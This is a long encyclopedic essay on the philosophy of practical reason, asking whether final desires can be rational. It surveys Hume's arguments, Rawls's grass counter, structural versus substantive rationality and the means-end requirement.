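# Can final desires be rational or irrational?

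## What the question asks

A final desire is a desire for something for its own sake rather than for what else it might bring. Philosophers disagree about whether such a desire can be rational or irrational. Those in one tradition, which they trace to the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher David Hume, hold that rational standards apply only to how people pursue their ends. Their opponents think rational standards apply to the ends too, but disagree about what those standards are. The dispute belongs to the theory of practical reason and also bears on decision theory, the formal study of choice.

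The best-known test case comes from *A Theory of Justice* (Rawls, 1999), in which the American political philosopher John Rawls imagined a man whose only pleasure is to count blades of grass in park squares and on well-trimmed lawns. The man is otherwise intelligent and earns his living by solving hard mathematical problems. Rawls admitted that anyone who met him would first look for another explanation. Perhaps he has a neurotic aversion to company and counts grass to avoid people. Counting would then be a means, and one could ask, as with any means, whether it works and whether there is a less tedious way to be left alone.

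Suppose this explanation is false. Suppose also, going a little beyond Rawls, that the man is not counting for the sake of the pleasure. He would turn down a drug that gave him the same pleasure without the counting, because he wants the counting for its own sake. Many people would still be tempted to call his desire irrational, but it isn't obvious what they would mean.

### Kinds of desire

Philosophers use "desire" more broadly than most people do. The word covers cravings and passions, but also a mild wish to answer an email before lunch or a hope that a stranger's operation goes well. A desire in this sense need not be strong, feel like anything in particular, or concern something the person can affect.

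A person has an instrumental desire when she wants something because she believes it will help bring about something else she desires. The belief need not be true. Someone who wants a tablet for her headache has an instrumental desire for the tablet even if it is made of chalk. Final desires do not depend on a further desire in this way. Other writers call them ultimate desires, intrinsic desires or terminal goals.

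The usual way to get from an instrumental desire to a final one is to keep asking why. In *Concerning Moral Sentiment*, an appendix to his second *Enquiry* of 1751, Hume asks a man why he exercises. The man says he wants to keep his health, and he wants health because sickness is painful. Asked why he hates pain, he has no reason to give. Hume also lets him say that he needs health to do his work, that he works to get money, and that money is the instrument of pleasure. The questions end there too. Hume argues that they must end somewhere because we cannot go on forever wanting each thing for the sake of another, so "something must be desirable on its own account".

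This is a good argument that final desires exist. It does not show that all chains end in the same place, although both of Hume's happen to end at pleasure or pain. It also does not settle whether the final desire can be criticized. Hume denied that it can, but this needs a separate argument.

A person can want the same thing both for itself and for what it brings. A runner may want to be healthy because illness hurts and keeps her from work, and may also want health for itself. She can test this by imagining that being healthy made no difference to her pain or her work. If she would still want it, she has a final desire as well as an instrumental one. Most people want money for what it buys, while a miser wants it for itself. Whether a desire is final depends on how a person wants a thing, so we can't identify final desires by listing their objects.

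A desire can be final even if the person has an answer to "why do you want that?" In *Quirky Desires and Well-Being*, Bruckner (2016) uses the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe's notion of a desirability characterization, a description of the thing wanted that lets other people see what the person sees in it. His example is a woman who wants to watch the sunset from her deck and, when asked why, says that the colors are gorgeous. Her answer describes the sunset rather than something further it will produce, so her desire to watch it can still be final.

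A pro tanto desire counts for something, but other desires may outweigh it. A person can want to go to a party and also want to stay at home without being at fault, since each option has something to be said for it. A preference is comparative. She prefers staying at home if, all things considered, she wants that more than going. It would seem to be a fault, though, if she preferred each option to the other at the same time.

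If the grass counter has only a pro tanto desire to count grass, which gives way whenever he is hungry or a friend calls, he has an odd hobby. It is much stranger if he prefers counting to food, friends and everything else. Anyone who calls his desire irrational should specify which case they mean.

### Other complaints that sound like "irrational"

In ordinary speech "irrational" is a loose term of abuse, and it runs together several complaints that can come apart.

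A desire can be immoral, as in Bruckner's example of someone who desires to push unsuspecting pedestrians into the paths of buses. Some philosophers think such a desire is also irrational, but they need a further argument to show this. Becoming more rational also doesn't always make a person morally better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Rationality* (2023) adapts an example from Stephen Darwall in which Jo intends to kill Jay in the most violent way possible, believes that the most violent way is with a cleaver, and does not intend to use a cleaver. Intending to use the cleaver would correct the fault in Jo's thinking without making the killing any less monstrous.

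A desire can be imprudent, meaning bad for the person who has it. A father who wants to give a kidney to his daughter may end up worse off, but few people would call him irrational. Philosophers disagree about how closely imprudence and irrationality are connected. Rawls defined a person's aims as rational if the plan of life that is rational for that person provides for them, and he held that the same plan determines what is good for that person. He concluded that counting blades of grass is good for a man whose nature is to enjoy that and nothing else, if there is no feasible way to change him. Bruckner keeps the two ideas apart and presents his theory as one about what is good for a person, not about instrumental rationality. Other philosophers he discusses, including David Brink and Richard Kraut, deny that getting something as pointless as a heap of lint is good for anyone.

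People who call a desire "unhealthy" are criticizing its origin or the condition it is a symptom of. A reason in the explanatory sense is whatever explains what happened. A childhood aversion to people might be the reason the man counts grass, just as ice might be the reason a car skidded. A normative reason is a consideration that counts in favor of an act or attitude. Every desire has causes, including sensible desires, so identifying a desire's cause does not by itself show that there are no normative reasons for it or that the person is irrational to have it.

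Finally, a desire can just be unusual. Bruckner calls such desires "quirky", and his examples include wanting a saucer of mud, wanting to copy out *War and Peace* by hand, and wanting to make a giant ball of string. Rarity is poor evidence of irrationality, because some of the clearest cases of irrationality are common. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Practical Reason* gives the example of someone who reads a mystery novel for another hour while judging that she should go back to work on her conference paper.

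### Structural and substantive rationality

With those complaints out of the way, "irrational" still has two meanings, and most of what follows depends on keeping them separate.

Structural rationality is coherence among a person's own attitudes, and one can judge it without asking whether any single attitude is well founded. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a shopper who intends to buy groceries today, believes that to do so she must get on her bike now, and does not intend to get on her bike now. She breaks the means-end requirement, which forbids having an end, believing something to be the means to it, and yet failing to desire or intend that means. People who disagree about whether the trip is worth making can agree that her attitudes clash, and the same fault could arise with any other end and means. Because the fault lies in the combination of attitudes,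 she can repair it by getting on the bike or by giving up the shopping.

Substantive rationality is responding correctly to the reasons one has, which may include reasons to want some things and not others. The standard illustration is a man who intends to gamble his life savings on a horse race. He may be perfectly coherent, and may know the odds, want the thrill more than the money, and have made all the arrangements. Someone who calls him irrational in this sense means that he is failing to respond to strong normative reasons against the bet. To justify that charge, she needs to know something about his circumstances or evidence, beyond how his attitudes fit together, and she has to take a position on what counts as a reason.

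The grass counter is not structurally irrational so far, because we have considered only one of his desires and it has nothing to clash with. Suppose we add that he wants to count a certain lawn before the mower arrives, believes that he must therefore set out at six, and has no desire to set out at six. These attitudes do clash, but a birdwatcher could make the same mistake, and correcting it would only get the grass counter to the lawn on time. People object to him because they think nothing about counting grass gives anyone a reason to want to do it for its own sake, and that is a complaint about substantive rationality. Nearly any criticism of a single final desire is a complaint of this kind. A desire for a self-contradictory state of affairs might be an exception, since the philosopher John Broome allows that some attitudes, such as a belief in an outright contradiction, are structurally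 irrational on their own.

Benjamin Kiesewetter and others try to reduce the structural standard to the substantive one. On their account, a combination of attitudes is incoherent when, whatever the person's situation, at least one of the attitudes must fail to fit her reasons. This works well for contradictory beliefs, since no body of evidence could be sufficient for both, but less well for aims. Suppose the shopper's reasons permit her to go to the supermarket but do not require it. Then they also seem to permit her not to get on the bike, and her evidence supports the belief that the bike is the only way to get there. Each attitude is fine on its own, yet together they are incoherent. Kiesewetter answers that keeping an intention one will not carry out risks wasting resources, so she does have a reason against the combination. This answer is more convincing for intentions, which tie up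 time and effort, than it would be for desires, many of which a person can hold without using either.

### Who gets to use the word

Some philosophers who accept the distinction refuse to call the substantive kind "rationality". T. M. Scanlon took this position in 1998, and Broome takes it too. They think "irrational" is the wrong word for wanting what there is no reason to want, though they do not deny that people have reasons or that someone can have such a desire.

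One argument for the restriction starts from a case of Broome's. Lois eats a piece of fish without knowing that it contains salmonella. The salmonella is a decisive reason not to eat the fish, but Lois is not irrational. Whether a person is rational seems to depend only on what is in her mind, but her reasons can change while her mind stays the same, so being rational cannot be the same as responding correctly to reasons. Defenders of substantive rationality reply that it only requires people to respond to the reasons their evidence makes available, and Lois has no evidence about the salmonella. This reply seems to handle the case, but it does not force anyone to give up the narrower usage.

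Broome (2007), in *Is rationality normative?*, asked whether the fact that rationality requires something of you gives you a reason to do it, and found no satisfactory argument that it does. If he is right, a drawback of the narrower usage is that someone who learns that her desires are irrational has not yet learned of any reason to change them.

Some of the disagreement over whether final desires can be irrational may be about the word "irrational". Two philosophers might agree that a man who wants to count grass for its own sake has no reason to want this and plenty of reason to want other things. One follows Broome and says that the man is rational but wants something not worth wanting, while the other calls him irrational. They appear to disagree only about the word. A third philosopher holds what Hubin, in *What's Special about Humeanism*, describes as the Humean view of reasons, that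 all reasons rest in the end on what the agent happens to want or care about. Her disagreement with the other two is about more than the word, because she thinks that only the man's own desires and concerns could count against his wanting to count grass. So a philosopher who says that final desires cannot be irrational may mean that there are never reasons against them, or only that "irrational" means "incoherent".

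### The main positions

Hubin calls Humeanism "the theory to beat". Some form of it seems to underlie the accounts of rationality that predominate in the social sciences and in decision theory. He adds that its rivals have little in common beyond rejecting it, and that most of them still grant that a person's desires usually give her reasons. Broome (1993), in *Can a Humean be moderate?*, divides the Humeans themselves into two camps, which gives four positions to keep in view:

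1. Extreme Humeanism is the view that no set of preferences whatever is irrational, however bizarre the preferences or however badly they fit together.
2. Moderate Humeanism is the view that no preference is irrational on its own, but that a set of preferences can be, either because preferences about means do not match preferences about ends or because the set breaks a consistency condition such as transitivity (whoever prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C).
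3. Some views hold that desires answer to value, so that a person can be right or wrong in what she wants, much as she can in what she believes; Alex Gregory's *Desire as Belief* (2021) defends a strong version, on which to desire something simply is to believe that there is a reason to bring it about.
4. Kantian views hold that anyone who wills anything at all is thereby committed to certain principles, and that these principles supply ends which a rational agent must have whatever else she happens to want.

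## Hume's argument that reason cannot condemn a passion

Both kinds of Humean draw on one short section of Hume's *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), *Of the influencing motives of the will*. In it, Hume attacked the old view that reason and passion compete for control of a person and that reason ought to win. Piper (1988), in *Hume on Rational Final Ends*, identifies Hume's opponents as moral rationalists such as Samuel Clarke and William Wollaston, who believed that working out by pure thought which actions are right is enough to move a person to do them.

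Hume uses "passion" for any desire, aversion or emotion, including quiet ones such as kindness to children, so final desires are passions. He uses "reason" only for the ability to discover what is true or false. Anyone who counts good judgment about what to want as part of reason is using the word differently from Hume.

Hume gives two arguments, one about what can move people to act and one about what sort of thing a passion is. Only the second, if it works, protects final desires from criticism, though the two are easily confused.

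### What moves people to act

The argument about motivation goes roughly like this:

1. All reasoning is either demonstration, which traces relations among ideas as mathematics does, or probable reasoning, which draws on experience to discover causes and effects.
2. Demonstration alone never moves anyone. A merchant adds up his accounts because he wants to know what the total will do for him when he pays his debts or goes to market.
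3. Probable reasoning alone never moves anyone either. It can show that one thing causes another, but this makes no difference to a person who is indifferent to both.
4. So reason alone never produces an action.
5. Only a contrary impulse can hold back a passion, and an impulse that could do this could also have produced an action by itself.
6. So reason alone cannot hold back a passion.

From this Hume draws the best-known line in the section, "Reason is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions."

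One might object to step 3 that people change course all the time when they learn something. In Piper's example, someone discovers a cherry pie on a table and walks over to it. Piper replies on Hume's behalf that the discovery is necessary for walking to the table but adds no motivation of its own, since it would not have moved someone who didn't want pie. But by the same test, the desire seems to add no motivation either, since someone who wanted pie but hadn't noticed this one would not have walked to the table. Hume can answer that this person would at least have gone looking for pie. The best version of his point is probably that a desire can set off a search for facts, while a fact about pie does not set off a search for a desire.

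Millgram (1995), in *Was Hume a Humean?*, places the problem earlier, in step 1. People who believe in practical reasoning, meaning reasoning that ends in a decision or intention rather than a belief, will say that Hume left it off his list. Hume cannot show that it doesn't exist by listing two other kinds of reasoning.

Even if the argument succeeds, it shows only that reason has no power over passions, which is weaker than showing that reason can find no fault with them. For all the argument shows, a person could correctly conclude that her desire was irrational and go on having it at full strength. To rule this out, Hume has to show that passions cannot be irrational.

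### What a passion is

He tries to do this in a single paragraph:

1. A passion is an "original existence" and not a copy of anything else. When Hume is angry he is simply in a certain state, as he is when he is thirsty, or sick, or more than five foot high.
2. Something can conflict with truth and reason only if it represents an object and fails to agree with it, as a mistaken idea does.
3. So a passion cannot conflict with truth and reason.

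Hume treats "contrary to reason" and "contrary to truth" as the same thing. He defends this later in the *Treatise*, where he defines reason as the discovery of truth or falsehood.

Hume allows that a passion may be called unreasonable in two senses. In the first, the passion rests on a belief in something that does not exist, as when a man fears a burglar who isn't there. In the second, the person acts on the passion but chooses means that will not achieve the end, because he has misjudged what causes what. But even in these cases, Hume says, properly speaking, the judgment is unreasonable rather than the passion.

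A desire based on a false belief usually stops once the belief is corrected. Hume says that he may want a piece of fruit because he thinks it tastes excellent, but his longing stops once someone convinces him that it doesn't. This is a claim about psychology, and Millgram shows how little it implies about rationality by imagining a man who realizes that a persimmon is unripe and still wants to eat it. Most people would stop wanting it, but on Hume's account the man is making no mistake, since his belief about the persimmon is now true and desires can't be false. Later theories of corrected desire address whether a desire that would not survive correction is itself defective.

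A passion can also seem unreasonable without resting on a false belief. In *Hume's experimental psychology and the idea of erroneous preferences*, the economist Robert Sugden (2021) imagines enjoying a mild English summer day, reading that there is extreme heat in southern Europe, and feeling proud of the English climate because he was born in England. The beliefs behind this pride are true. But if it makes sense to ask whether the pride is reasonable, the answer seems to be no, since he can take no credit for where he was born.

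### The finger, the stranger and the lesser good

Hume illustrates his conclusion with three preferences that he says are not contrary to reason:

- preferring the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of his finger;
- accepting complete ruin for himself in order to spare someone he has never met the slightest discomfort;
- preferring what he himself acknowledges to be his lesser good to his greater.

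Hume says it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on one's finger, or to choose one's own ruin to spare a stranger the slightest uneasiness. If he had given only the first example, which is extremely selfish, readers might have concluded that reason permits self-interest without limit. Together with the extremely selfless second example, it shows that on Hume's view reason does not require people to favor either themselves or others.

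Neither example involves a factual mistake. The man who prefers the destruction of the world to a scratched finger knows what that destruction would involve, and he does not mistake a scratch for a fatal wound. If he thought the scratch would kill him, he would be unreasonable in the sense Hume allows, and telling him the truth might change his preference.

Preferring one's lesser good is a different sort of case, because the person's preference goes against his own assessment. Hume generally uses "good" for pleasure and "evil" for pain, so the natural reading is that a man knows one option would bring him more pleasure but wants the other more. Hume compares this to a one-pound weight that raises a hundred pounds because of where it is placed. A small pleasure close at hand can move someone more than a great one far away. Hume thinks this is no more contrary to reason than the behavior of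 the weights, and so he denies that reason requires prudence.

"Good" cannot simply mean "what the man prefers", because the example would then describe someone who prefers what he does not prefer. Hume also does not say that the man judges he ought to choose the greater good. Adding that judgment would raise questions about weakness of will that are not part of Hume's example.

Hume claims that when a passion involves no false judgment, the understanding can neither justify nor condemn it. People often misread his phrase "not contrary to reason" as "rational", but he does not call it rational to prefer the end of the world to a scratch, or to prefer the scratch. He can still find someone with the first preference appalling, because he thinks moral judgments come from sentiments of pleasure and disgust at people's characters, but that judgment is not a charge of irrationality.

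### The argument that reasons run out

In the appendix to his moral *Enquiry*, Hume gives a different argument for a similar conclusion. He starts from the chain of questions about exercise, health and pain, which has to end in something people want for its own sake. He infers that reason can never account for the ultimate ends of action, and that these ends appeal entirely to people's sentiments and affections.

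Piper finds a more explicit version in Francis Hutcheson, Hume's ally against the rationalists. Hutcheson asked whether there could be "exciting reasons" for an ultimate end, meaning truths that move someone to adopt it. He answered that such reasons show that an object helps achieve some further end. An end with such a reason would therefore be a means to something else, not an ultimate end.

This argument needs the claim that only facts about what a thing leads to can count for or against wanting it. The argument does not establish that claim, and a critic of Hume will deny it. When Bruckner's sunset watcher says that the colors are gorgeous, she seems to give a reason, and it is not a fact about what watching the sunset leads to. If her answer is a good one, the questions can stop at a reason. A chain of evidence for a belief also has to stop somewhere, perhaps with what a person sees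 in front of her, but she can still be wrong about what she sees, or careless in trusting her eyes in bad light. Similarly, a desire is not beyond criticism just because a chain of justification ends with it.

### Desires seem to be about things

Hume's case therefore rests mostly on the argument from the nature of passions, and its first premise looks false. Piper points out that people hope *for* something and are afraid *of* something. She doubts that anyone could tell grief from fear or aversion by the knotted stomach and racing heart alone. To tell them apart, we need to know that one is about the death of a friend and another about a threat of violence. The passions in Hume's own examples are also about something, since we can't say what the man prefers to a scratch on his finger without mentioning the destruction of the world.

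Piper does not think this is enough to defend the rational criticism of ends. If a passion involves the thought of an object, that thought can be faulty when the object is impossible. Her example is someone who wants to be fashionably thin and to eat Black Forest torte on demand, though metabolism rather than logic makes this impossible, and a round square would be a stricter example. She argues that ruling out such cases only requires an end to be possible. The three preferences easily meet that requirement, so on her view Hume was right that they are not irrational but gave the wrong explanation.

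Millgram traces Hume's claim that passions represent nothing to Hume's theory of thought. Hume took an idea to be much like a mental picture, which is about a thing because it resembles that thing and derives from it. He then had to explain the difference between believing that there is a golden mountain and merely imagining one. Adding something to the picture would not help, since painting the word "belief" across the top of a landscape would only produce a picture of a landscape with writing in the sky. So Hume said that the belief is the brighter or more forceful picture, and he ranked memories, beliefs, judgments of probability and imaginings on a single scale of "vivacity". But desire has no sensible place on this scale, because more evidence makes a belief more vivid without ever turning it into a desire. Millgram concludes that Hume had to take desires off the scale by denying that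 they represent anything. Hardly anyone now accepts the theory of mental pictures, and Millgram warns that people who reject it cannot use the arguments that depend on it.

Sugden is more sympathetic. He reads Hume as describing desires as feelings that draw people toward the idea of an object and that do not have the form of statements, and he thinks this account fits modern experimental psychology well. The account is plausible for a sudden craving set off by the smell of coffee, but it is harder to apply to a preference about who should inherit a house in thirty years, which seems to consist mostly of thoughts about who gets what.

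### Direction of fit

Philosophers who try to repair Hume's argument today usually grant that desires represent things, but say that they do so in a different way from beliefs. The standard illustration is Elizabeth Anscombe's example of a shopping list. A man shops with a list of what to buy, while a detective follows him and writes down what he puts in his basket. The two lists may end up identical. But suppose the man has put coffee in his basket. If his own list has tea on it instead, the mistake is in the basket, whereas if the detective's list has tea on it instead, the mistake is in the list. Beliefs are like the detective's list because they are supposed to match the world. Desires are like the shopper's list because a person with a desire aims to make the world match it. Philosophers call this a difference in direction of fit.

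Hume's argument can then be made without the false premise. An attitude can conflict with the truth only if it commits a person to things being a certain way. A desire has a content, such as that there be tea in the house, but it isn't false when there is no tea, because having the desire doesn't commit anyone to there being some. So a desire, as such, cannot conflict with the truth.

This seems right, but Hume wanted to show that a desire cannot be contrary to *reason*. The repaired argument shows that only if nothing but falsehood can make a state contrary to reason, and there are good grounds to doubt this. Even for beliefs, being irrational is different from being false. A man who believes that his train will be late because his horoscope hinted at it has an irrational belief, even if the train is late. Intentions are a closer comparison, because they have the same direction of fit as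 desires. The shopper with no intention of getting on her bike need not believe anything false, but most philosophers think that she is irrational.

A shopping list can also be bad without being inaccurate. If a man with a small kitchen and no guests writes down forty kilos of salt, a friend might reasonably question the list. A Humean will answer that the list is bad only in light of other things the man wants, such as room to move in his kitchen. The Humean may be right, but this is a substantive view about what makes lists bad, and it does not follow from the fact that the list has the shopper's direction of fit. Some of Hume's critics would also reject the sharp division between the two lists. Millgram asks why a mental state could not both be guided by the world and guide action, as emotions seem to do, and theories on which desires represent value develop this idea.

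The repair makes the premise credible, but it also allows a charge of inconsistency that Hume's own version excluded. This is a problem for anyone who wants desires to be wholly beyond rational criticism. If desires are bare feelings, Sugden notes, two of them may clash unpleasantly, but it is unclear what error a person makes by having both. If desires have contents, those contents can contradict each other, as when a person wants the window to be open and also wants it not to be. Such a conflict is no fault in pro tanto desires, but it gives critics a possible basis for objecting to a person's preferences as a set.

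### Calm passions

Hume argues that when people say reason overcame their anger or greed, a calm passion has in fact overcome a violent one. Calm passions, such as benevolence, the love of life and a general appetite for good, cause little disturbance, and people notice them mainly through their effects. Because reasoning is also calm, people confuse the two. Hume thinks the "strength of mind" people admire is a character in which calm passions usually prevail over violent ones.

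Some scholars have looked here for a standard that Hume could apply to ends, and Piper makes their case most carefully. Hume says that nearness distorts desire, so that people prefer a small enjoyment now and suffer lasting shame and sorrow for it. He also says that people correct for such distortions by taking a "steady and general" point of view, as they correct for distance when they judge the size or beauty of something far away. On this reading, a person's rational ends would be those she has when she steps back from her immediate situation, considers her life as a whole and takes account of the interests she shares with others.

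Piper then rejects the reading. Showing that passions follow regular laws does not show that the things people want are rational, any more than acid's regular effect on litmus paper makes the paper's color rational. Calmness is not much of a guide to rationality either, because someone can be calm and still convinced that her own interests come before everyone else's. Sugden adds that Hume describes calm and violent passions as the same kind of thing. A parent may calmly desire to earn an income, do her job well and look after her children. The relative strength of these desires will vary with her situation, and Hume's theory gives no basis for saying that she weights them correctly in one situation rather than another.

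Hume did not keep to this everywhere. His account of justice explains why people choose smaller benefits that come sooner over larger ones that come later. Sugden finds him writing there as if people had far-sighted true preferences and short-sightedness led them into error, and concludes that Hume's theory of mind does not support this. Hume could consistently say that far-sighted people get more of what they want in the long run. That gives anyone who cares about the long run a motive to cultivate calm passions, but it does not make short-sighted people irrational.

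### Was Hume a Humean?

"Humean" now often means "instrumentalist", someone who thinks that all practical reasoning is about how to satisfy desires one already has. Piper reads Hume more or less this way, as holding that people act rationally when they pursue their ends efficiently, whatever those ends are. Millgram thinks this reading makes Hume too moderate. Instrumentalists believe that reasoning about means puts a person under rational pressure to want the means, but Hume's two arguments, if they work at all, rule out that pressure too. If no passion can be contrary to reason, neither can the absence of a desire for the means. Suppose a man wants a persimmon, has no stronger desire, works out that there is one on top of the refrigerator, and yet forms no desire to fetch it. On Millgram's reading, Hume would not consider him irrational.

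Those who read Hume as an instrumentalist stress his claim that reason *alone* cannot move the will, which seems to leave room for reason working together with a desire. Millgram answers that nearly all reasoning needs premises, so if Hume meant only that practical reasoning needs a desire as a premise, he would have said nothing special about practical reasoning. Hume's two senses of "unreasonable" also favor Millgram. The second covers people who choose bad means because they have misjudged causes and effects, but not people who know the means to their end and don't bother to take them.

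Finlay, in *Against All Reason?*, agrees that Hume recognizes no rational norm of any kind. He knows of no passage in which Hume explicitly says that ignoring the means to one's end is compatible with reason, but he thinks this follows from Hume's claim that passions and actions are never contrary to reason. He reports that Jean Hampton (Hume Studies, 1995) found an explicit statement of it in the lesser-good example, where she took "greater good" to mean the means to an end one prefers more. Finlay objects that this reading makes Hume contradict himself about whether people can fail to take the means to their ends. The reading also fits poorly with Hume's habit of using "good" to mean pleasure. The case for a skeptical Hume is stronger if it rests on his general arguments and treats the example as a narrower point about prudence.

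Some readers find the skeptical view too implausible to attribute to Hume. Millgram quotes Nicholas Sturgeon, who sees it in the *Treatise* but finds it hard to believe Hume took it seriously. Hume may also have changed his mind. He later withdrew the claim that thoughts of the same object can differ only in vivacity, and Millgram notes that the appendix to the *Enquiry* sounds more instrumentalist. But the skeptical reading fits both the arguments in the *Treatise* and the exceptions Hume allows there.

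Hume's argument also gives no support to the requirement that desires be consistent. Sugden (2006), in *Hume's Non-Instrumental and Non-Propositional Decision Theory*, argues that desires without propositional content are not subject to the criteria of consistency that apply to propositions, and he does not regard this as a gap in Hume's theory that needs filling. Suppose one woman has both of Hume's most famous preferences, a combination Hume does not consider himself. She prefers her own ruin to a stranger's slight uneasiness, and the destruction of the world to a scratch on her finger. Suppose that, like most people, she also prefers a scratch to ruin. Transitivity then requires her to prefer the destruction of the world to the stranger's slight uneasiness, though the destruction of the world would presumably harm the stranger more. If she rejects this preference, her preferences are intransitive.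 A moderate Humean would call her irrational, but the Hume of the *Treatise* could not, unless she had made a mistake about the facts.

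## Desires that rest on false beliefs or poor means

Hume accepted that a passion can be called unreasonable when it rests on a false belief or when someone chooses bad means to satisfy it, though he thought the fault lay in the judgment. Nearly everyone agrees that such cases involve some error, but there is less agreement about what the error is and whether a final desire can ever involve it.

### The man who wants gin

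In *Internal and external reasons*, the British philosopher Bernard Williams imagines a man who wants a gin and tonic. The man believes that the bottle in front of him contains gin, but it contains petrol. Williams asks whether the man has a reason to mix the petrol with tonic and drink it. It would be odd to say that he does, and more natural to say that he only thinks he does. But if he drinks it, his desire and belief explain his action just as they would if the belief were true.

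Williams concludes that the man has no reason to drink. He bases this on a general account of reasons, which starts from a person's "subjective motivational set", or S. S includes desires in the ordinary sense, as well as dispositions to value things, patterns of emotional reaction, loyalties to people, and long-term projects, none of which need be selfish. On the "internal" reading of a claim about reasons, a person has a reason to do something only if it serves something in her S. In the crudest version of this view, every desire gives her a reason to do whatever would satisfy it. Williams amends this version so that a desire gives no reason for an act if the desire exists only because of a false belief, or if the person is wrong to think that the act would help satisfy it.

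Both conditions apply to the man with the bottle. He wants to drink from it only because he thinks it contains gin. His desire for gin rests on no mistake, but he is wrong to think that drinking from this bottle will satisfy it. Learning the truth would remove his desire to drink from the bottle but not his desire for gin.

New information can also give people reasons, or reveal reasons they already had. If there is real gin in the cupboard behind him, the man may unknowingly have a reason to open it. Williams thinks deliberation also does much more than check facts. Someone who wants an entertaining evening has to decide what would count as one. Someone with two projects may find that she can do both if she does them in the right order. A person may also imagine an outcome in more detail and stop wanting it, or start wanting something that had not occurred to her. Williams concludes that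 we should not think of S as fixed.

Deliberation still has to start from a person's existing motivations. Suppose a man has no interest in taking medicine he needs, no false belief explains this, and he could not come to want it by deliberating from his other motives. Williams accepts that this man has no internal reason to take the medicine, but adds that we seldom know that all these conditions hold.

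Williams also says that the man who drinks the petrol acts rationally relative to his false belief. His mistake means he has no reason to drink it, but it does not make him irrational.

### When the belief is irrational

In *Rationality and Reasons*, the British philosopher Derek Parfit denies that an irrational belief makes the desires that rest on it irrational, though it seems more likely to do so than a merely false one. He imagines wanting to smoke only because he believes that smoking will protect his health. He believes this because a neighbor smoked until the age of 100, and he lets this one case outweigh all the evidence that smoking kills. Parfit thinks that he would be responding badly to his reasons for belief but well to his reasons for desire. He compares this with wanting to smoke because he rationally believes that smoking will damage his health. If desires took on the rationality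 of the beliefs behind them, this second desire would be the rational one, and it clearly isn't.

The comparison shows that a rational belief is not enough to make a desire rational. But an irrational belief could still make a desire irrational, because a rational desire might need both a rational belief and the right connection between what the person believes and what she wants. The blog post *inherited irrationality* (2009) objects to Parfit along these lines. The smoker has plenty of evidence that smoking is dangerous, so it is foolish of him to smoke whether or not he realizes it.

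If substantive rationality means responding to the reasons one's evidence makes available, the post is right that the smoker's desire to smoke is irrational. Parfit is also right that the smoker only needs to correct his belief, because once he gives it up he should give up the desire too. Their disagreement is about his desire to smoke, and neither finds fault with his desire to be healthy.

### Wanting the means

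A person with no faulty beliefs can still fail to want the means to what she wants. The shopper who did not intend to get on her bike violated the means-end requirement on intentions, and a similar requirement seems to hold for desires. If you want a beer and believe you can get one at the pub, you should have some desire to go there.

This can look like a license for anything. Suppose a man wants revenge on his neighbor and believes that poisoning the neighbor's dog would achieve it. It would be strange to tell him that rationality requires him to want to poison the dog. Whether the requirement has this result depends on how we read it:

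- On the narrow-scope reading, if he desires revenge and believes that poisoning the dog is a means to it, then he is required to desire to poison the dog.
- On the wide-scope reading, he is required not to combine three things: desiring revenge, believing that poisoning the dog is a means to it, and not desiring to poison the dog.

Defenders of the requirement usually accept the wide-scope reading, as Broome does for the parallel requirement on intentions. On this reading, the man can comply by giving up either his desire for revenge or the belief, though giving up the belief would be a different fault if he has good evidence for it.

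So the wide-scope requirement can count against a final desire only as part of a combination, as with the grass counter who had no desire to set out at six.

The requirement still seems too demanding. Someone with a mild desire for shorter fingernails presumably knows that a chainsaw would shorten them, but he isn't irrational for having no desire to use one. One solution is to apply the requirement only when a person is attending to the fact that the means would get her something she wants. Her attention has to be a condition for the requirement to apply, not part of the combination it forbids, because otherwise she could comply by thinking about something else.

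The requirement also applies to desires that can't affect what someone does. Suppose Sarah wants to avoid extreme and unnecessary pain, and learns that she is about to be taken to a dentist, against her will, to have a tooth pulled for no reason. She can do nothing about it, but if she doesn't care at all whether her captors leave her alone, something is wrong with her attitudes.

### Are instrumental desires separate states?

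Some philosophers think rationality cannot require us to form an instrumental desire in addition to a final desire and a belief about means. According to Michael Smith, an instrumental desire is just those two states "standing in a suitable relation", not a further state of mind. Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder hold a similar view, as does Neil Sinhababu. Cox (2020) calls the thesis constitutivism in *Constitutivism about Instrumental Desire and Introspective Belief*. On this view, a woman who wants a beer and connects this desire with her belief that she can get one at the pub already wants to go to the pub, so she has no extra desire to form.

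A shopper can remember that she wants milk without remembering why. This is one reason to doubt the view, because it suggests that she has stored the desire for milk separately from the desire and belief that led to it. But a defender of the view can say that the original desire and belief simply dispose her to think of milk when she is in the shop.

In a stronger objection, a woman wants pleasure, believes that the coffee at a café called CoffeeWorld is pleasant, and so wants to go there next week. Then a friend tells her that the coffee is awful. She believes him but doesn't connect this with her plans. She says the coffee isn't good if someone asks about it, but when asked about next week, she still says she wants to go. If her desire to go had consisted of her desire for pleasure and her belief about the coffee, it would have ended when the belief did.

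Smith and the others might say that her desire to visit has become a final desire, just as someone who takes up ballet to impress a man can come to love ballet. But the woman will probably drop the idea as soon as someone reminds her why she wanted to go, and people don't usually give up things they want for their own sake so easily. They might say instead that only an intention remains, since intentions tend to persist after people stop thinking about the grounds for them. But suppose CoffeeWorld is in a distant country and she has only ever daydreamed about going. Then she never intended to go, but her wish could still outlast the belief.

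The case is convincing evidence that an instrumental desire can outlast the belief that produced it. It is less clearly a defense of the means-end requirement, because the woman isn't failing to want a means to her end. She still wants something she no longer considers a means, and to criticize that we need a companion requirement to drop instrumental desires that have lost their support. Smith's view is also more compatible with the means-end requirement than it first seems. He allows that a person can desire an end and have a belief about the means without putting the two together, perhaps because she is tired or the inference is long. A requirement to put them together would rule out much the same failures as the means-end requirement.

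### Curing hunger by suicide

Broome, and later Ralph Wedgwood, gave what looks like a clear counterexample to the requirement. A hungry man wants to be rid of his hunger and believes that killing himself would get rid of it. Surely rationality does not require him to want to kill himself.

One reply is that the requirement usually doesn't apply to hungry people, because they rarely notice this way of ending their hunger. This is true but doesn't help much, since the requirement still applies to anyone who has heard the example.

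Another reply is that he can comply by giving up the desire to be rid of his hunger. That desire may sound reasonable only because we confuse it with a desire to be full, which killing himself would not satisfy.

Another reply is that the requirement covers only the means to satisfying one's final desires, and this restriction has independent support. Suppose a woman wants money only because she thinks it will make her happy. A lucrative job that will make her miserable is a means to money, but it would be silly to say that she is therefore required to want the job. The hungry man's case may be similar. He might want food for its own sake, and want to be rid of his hunger only because he wants food.

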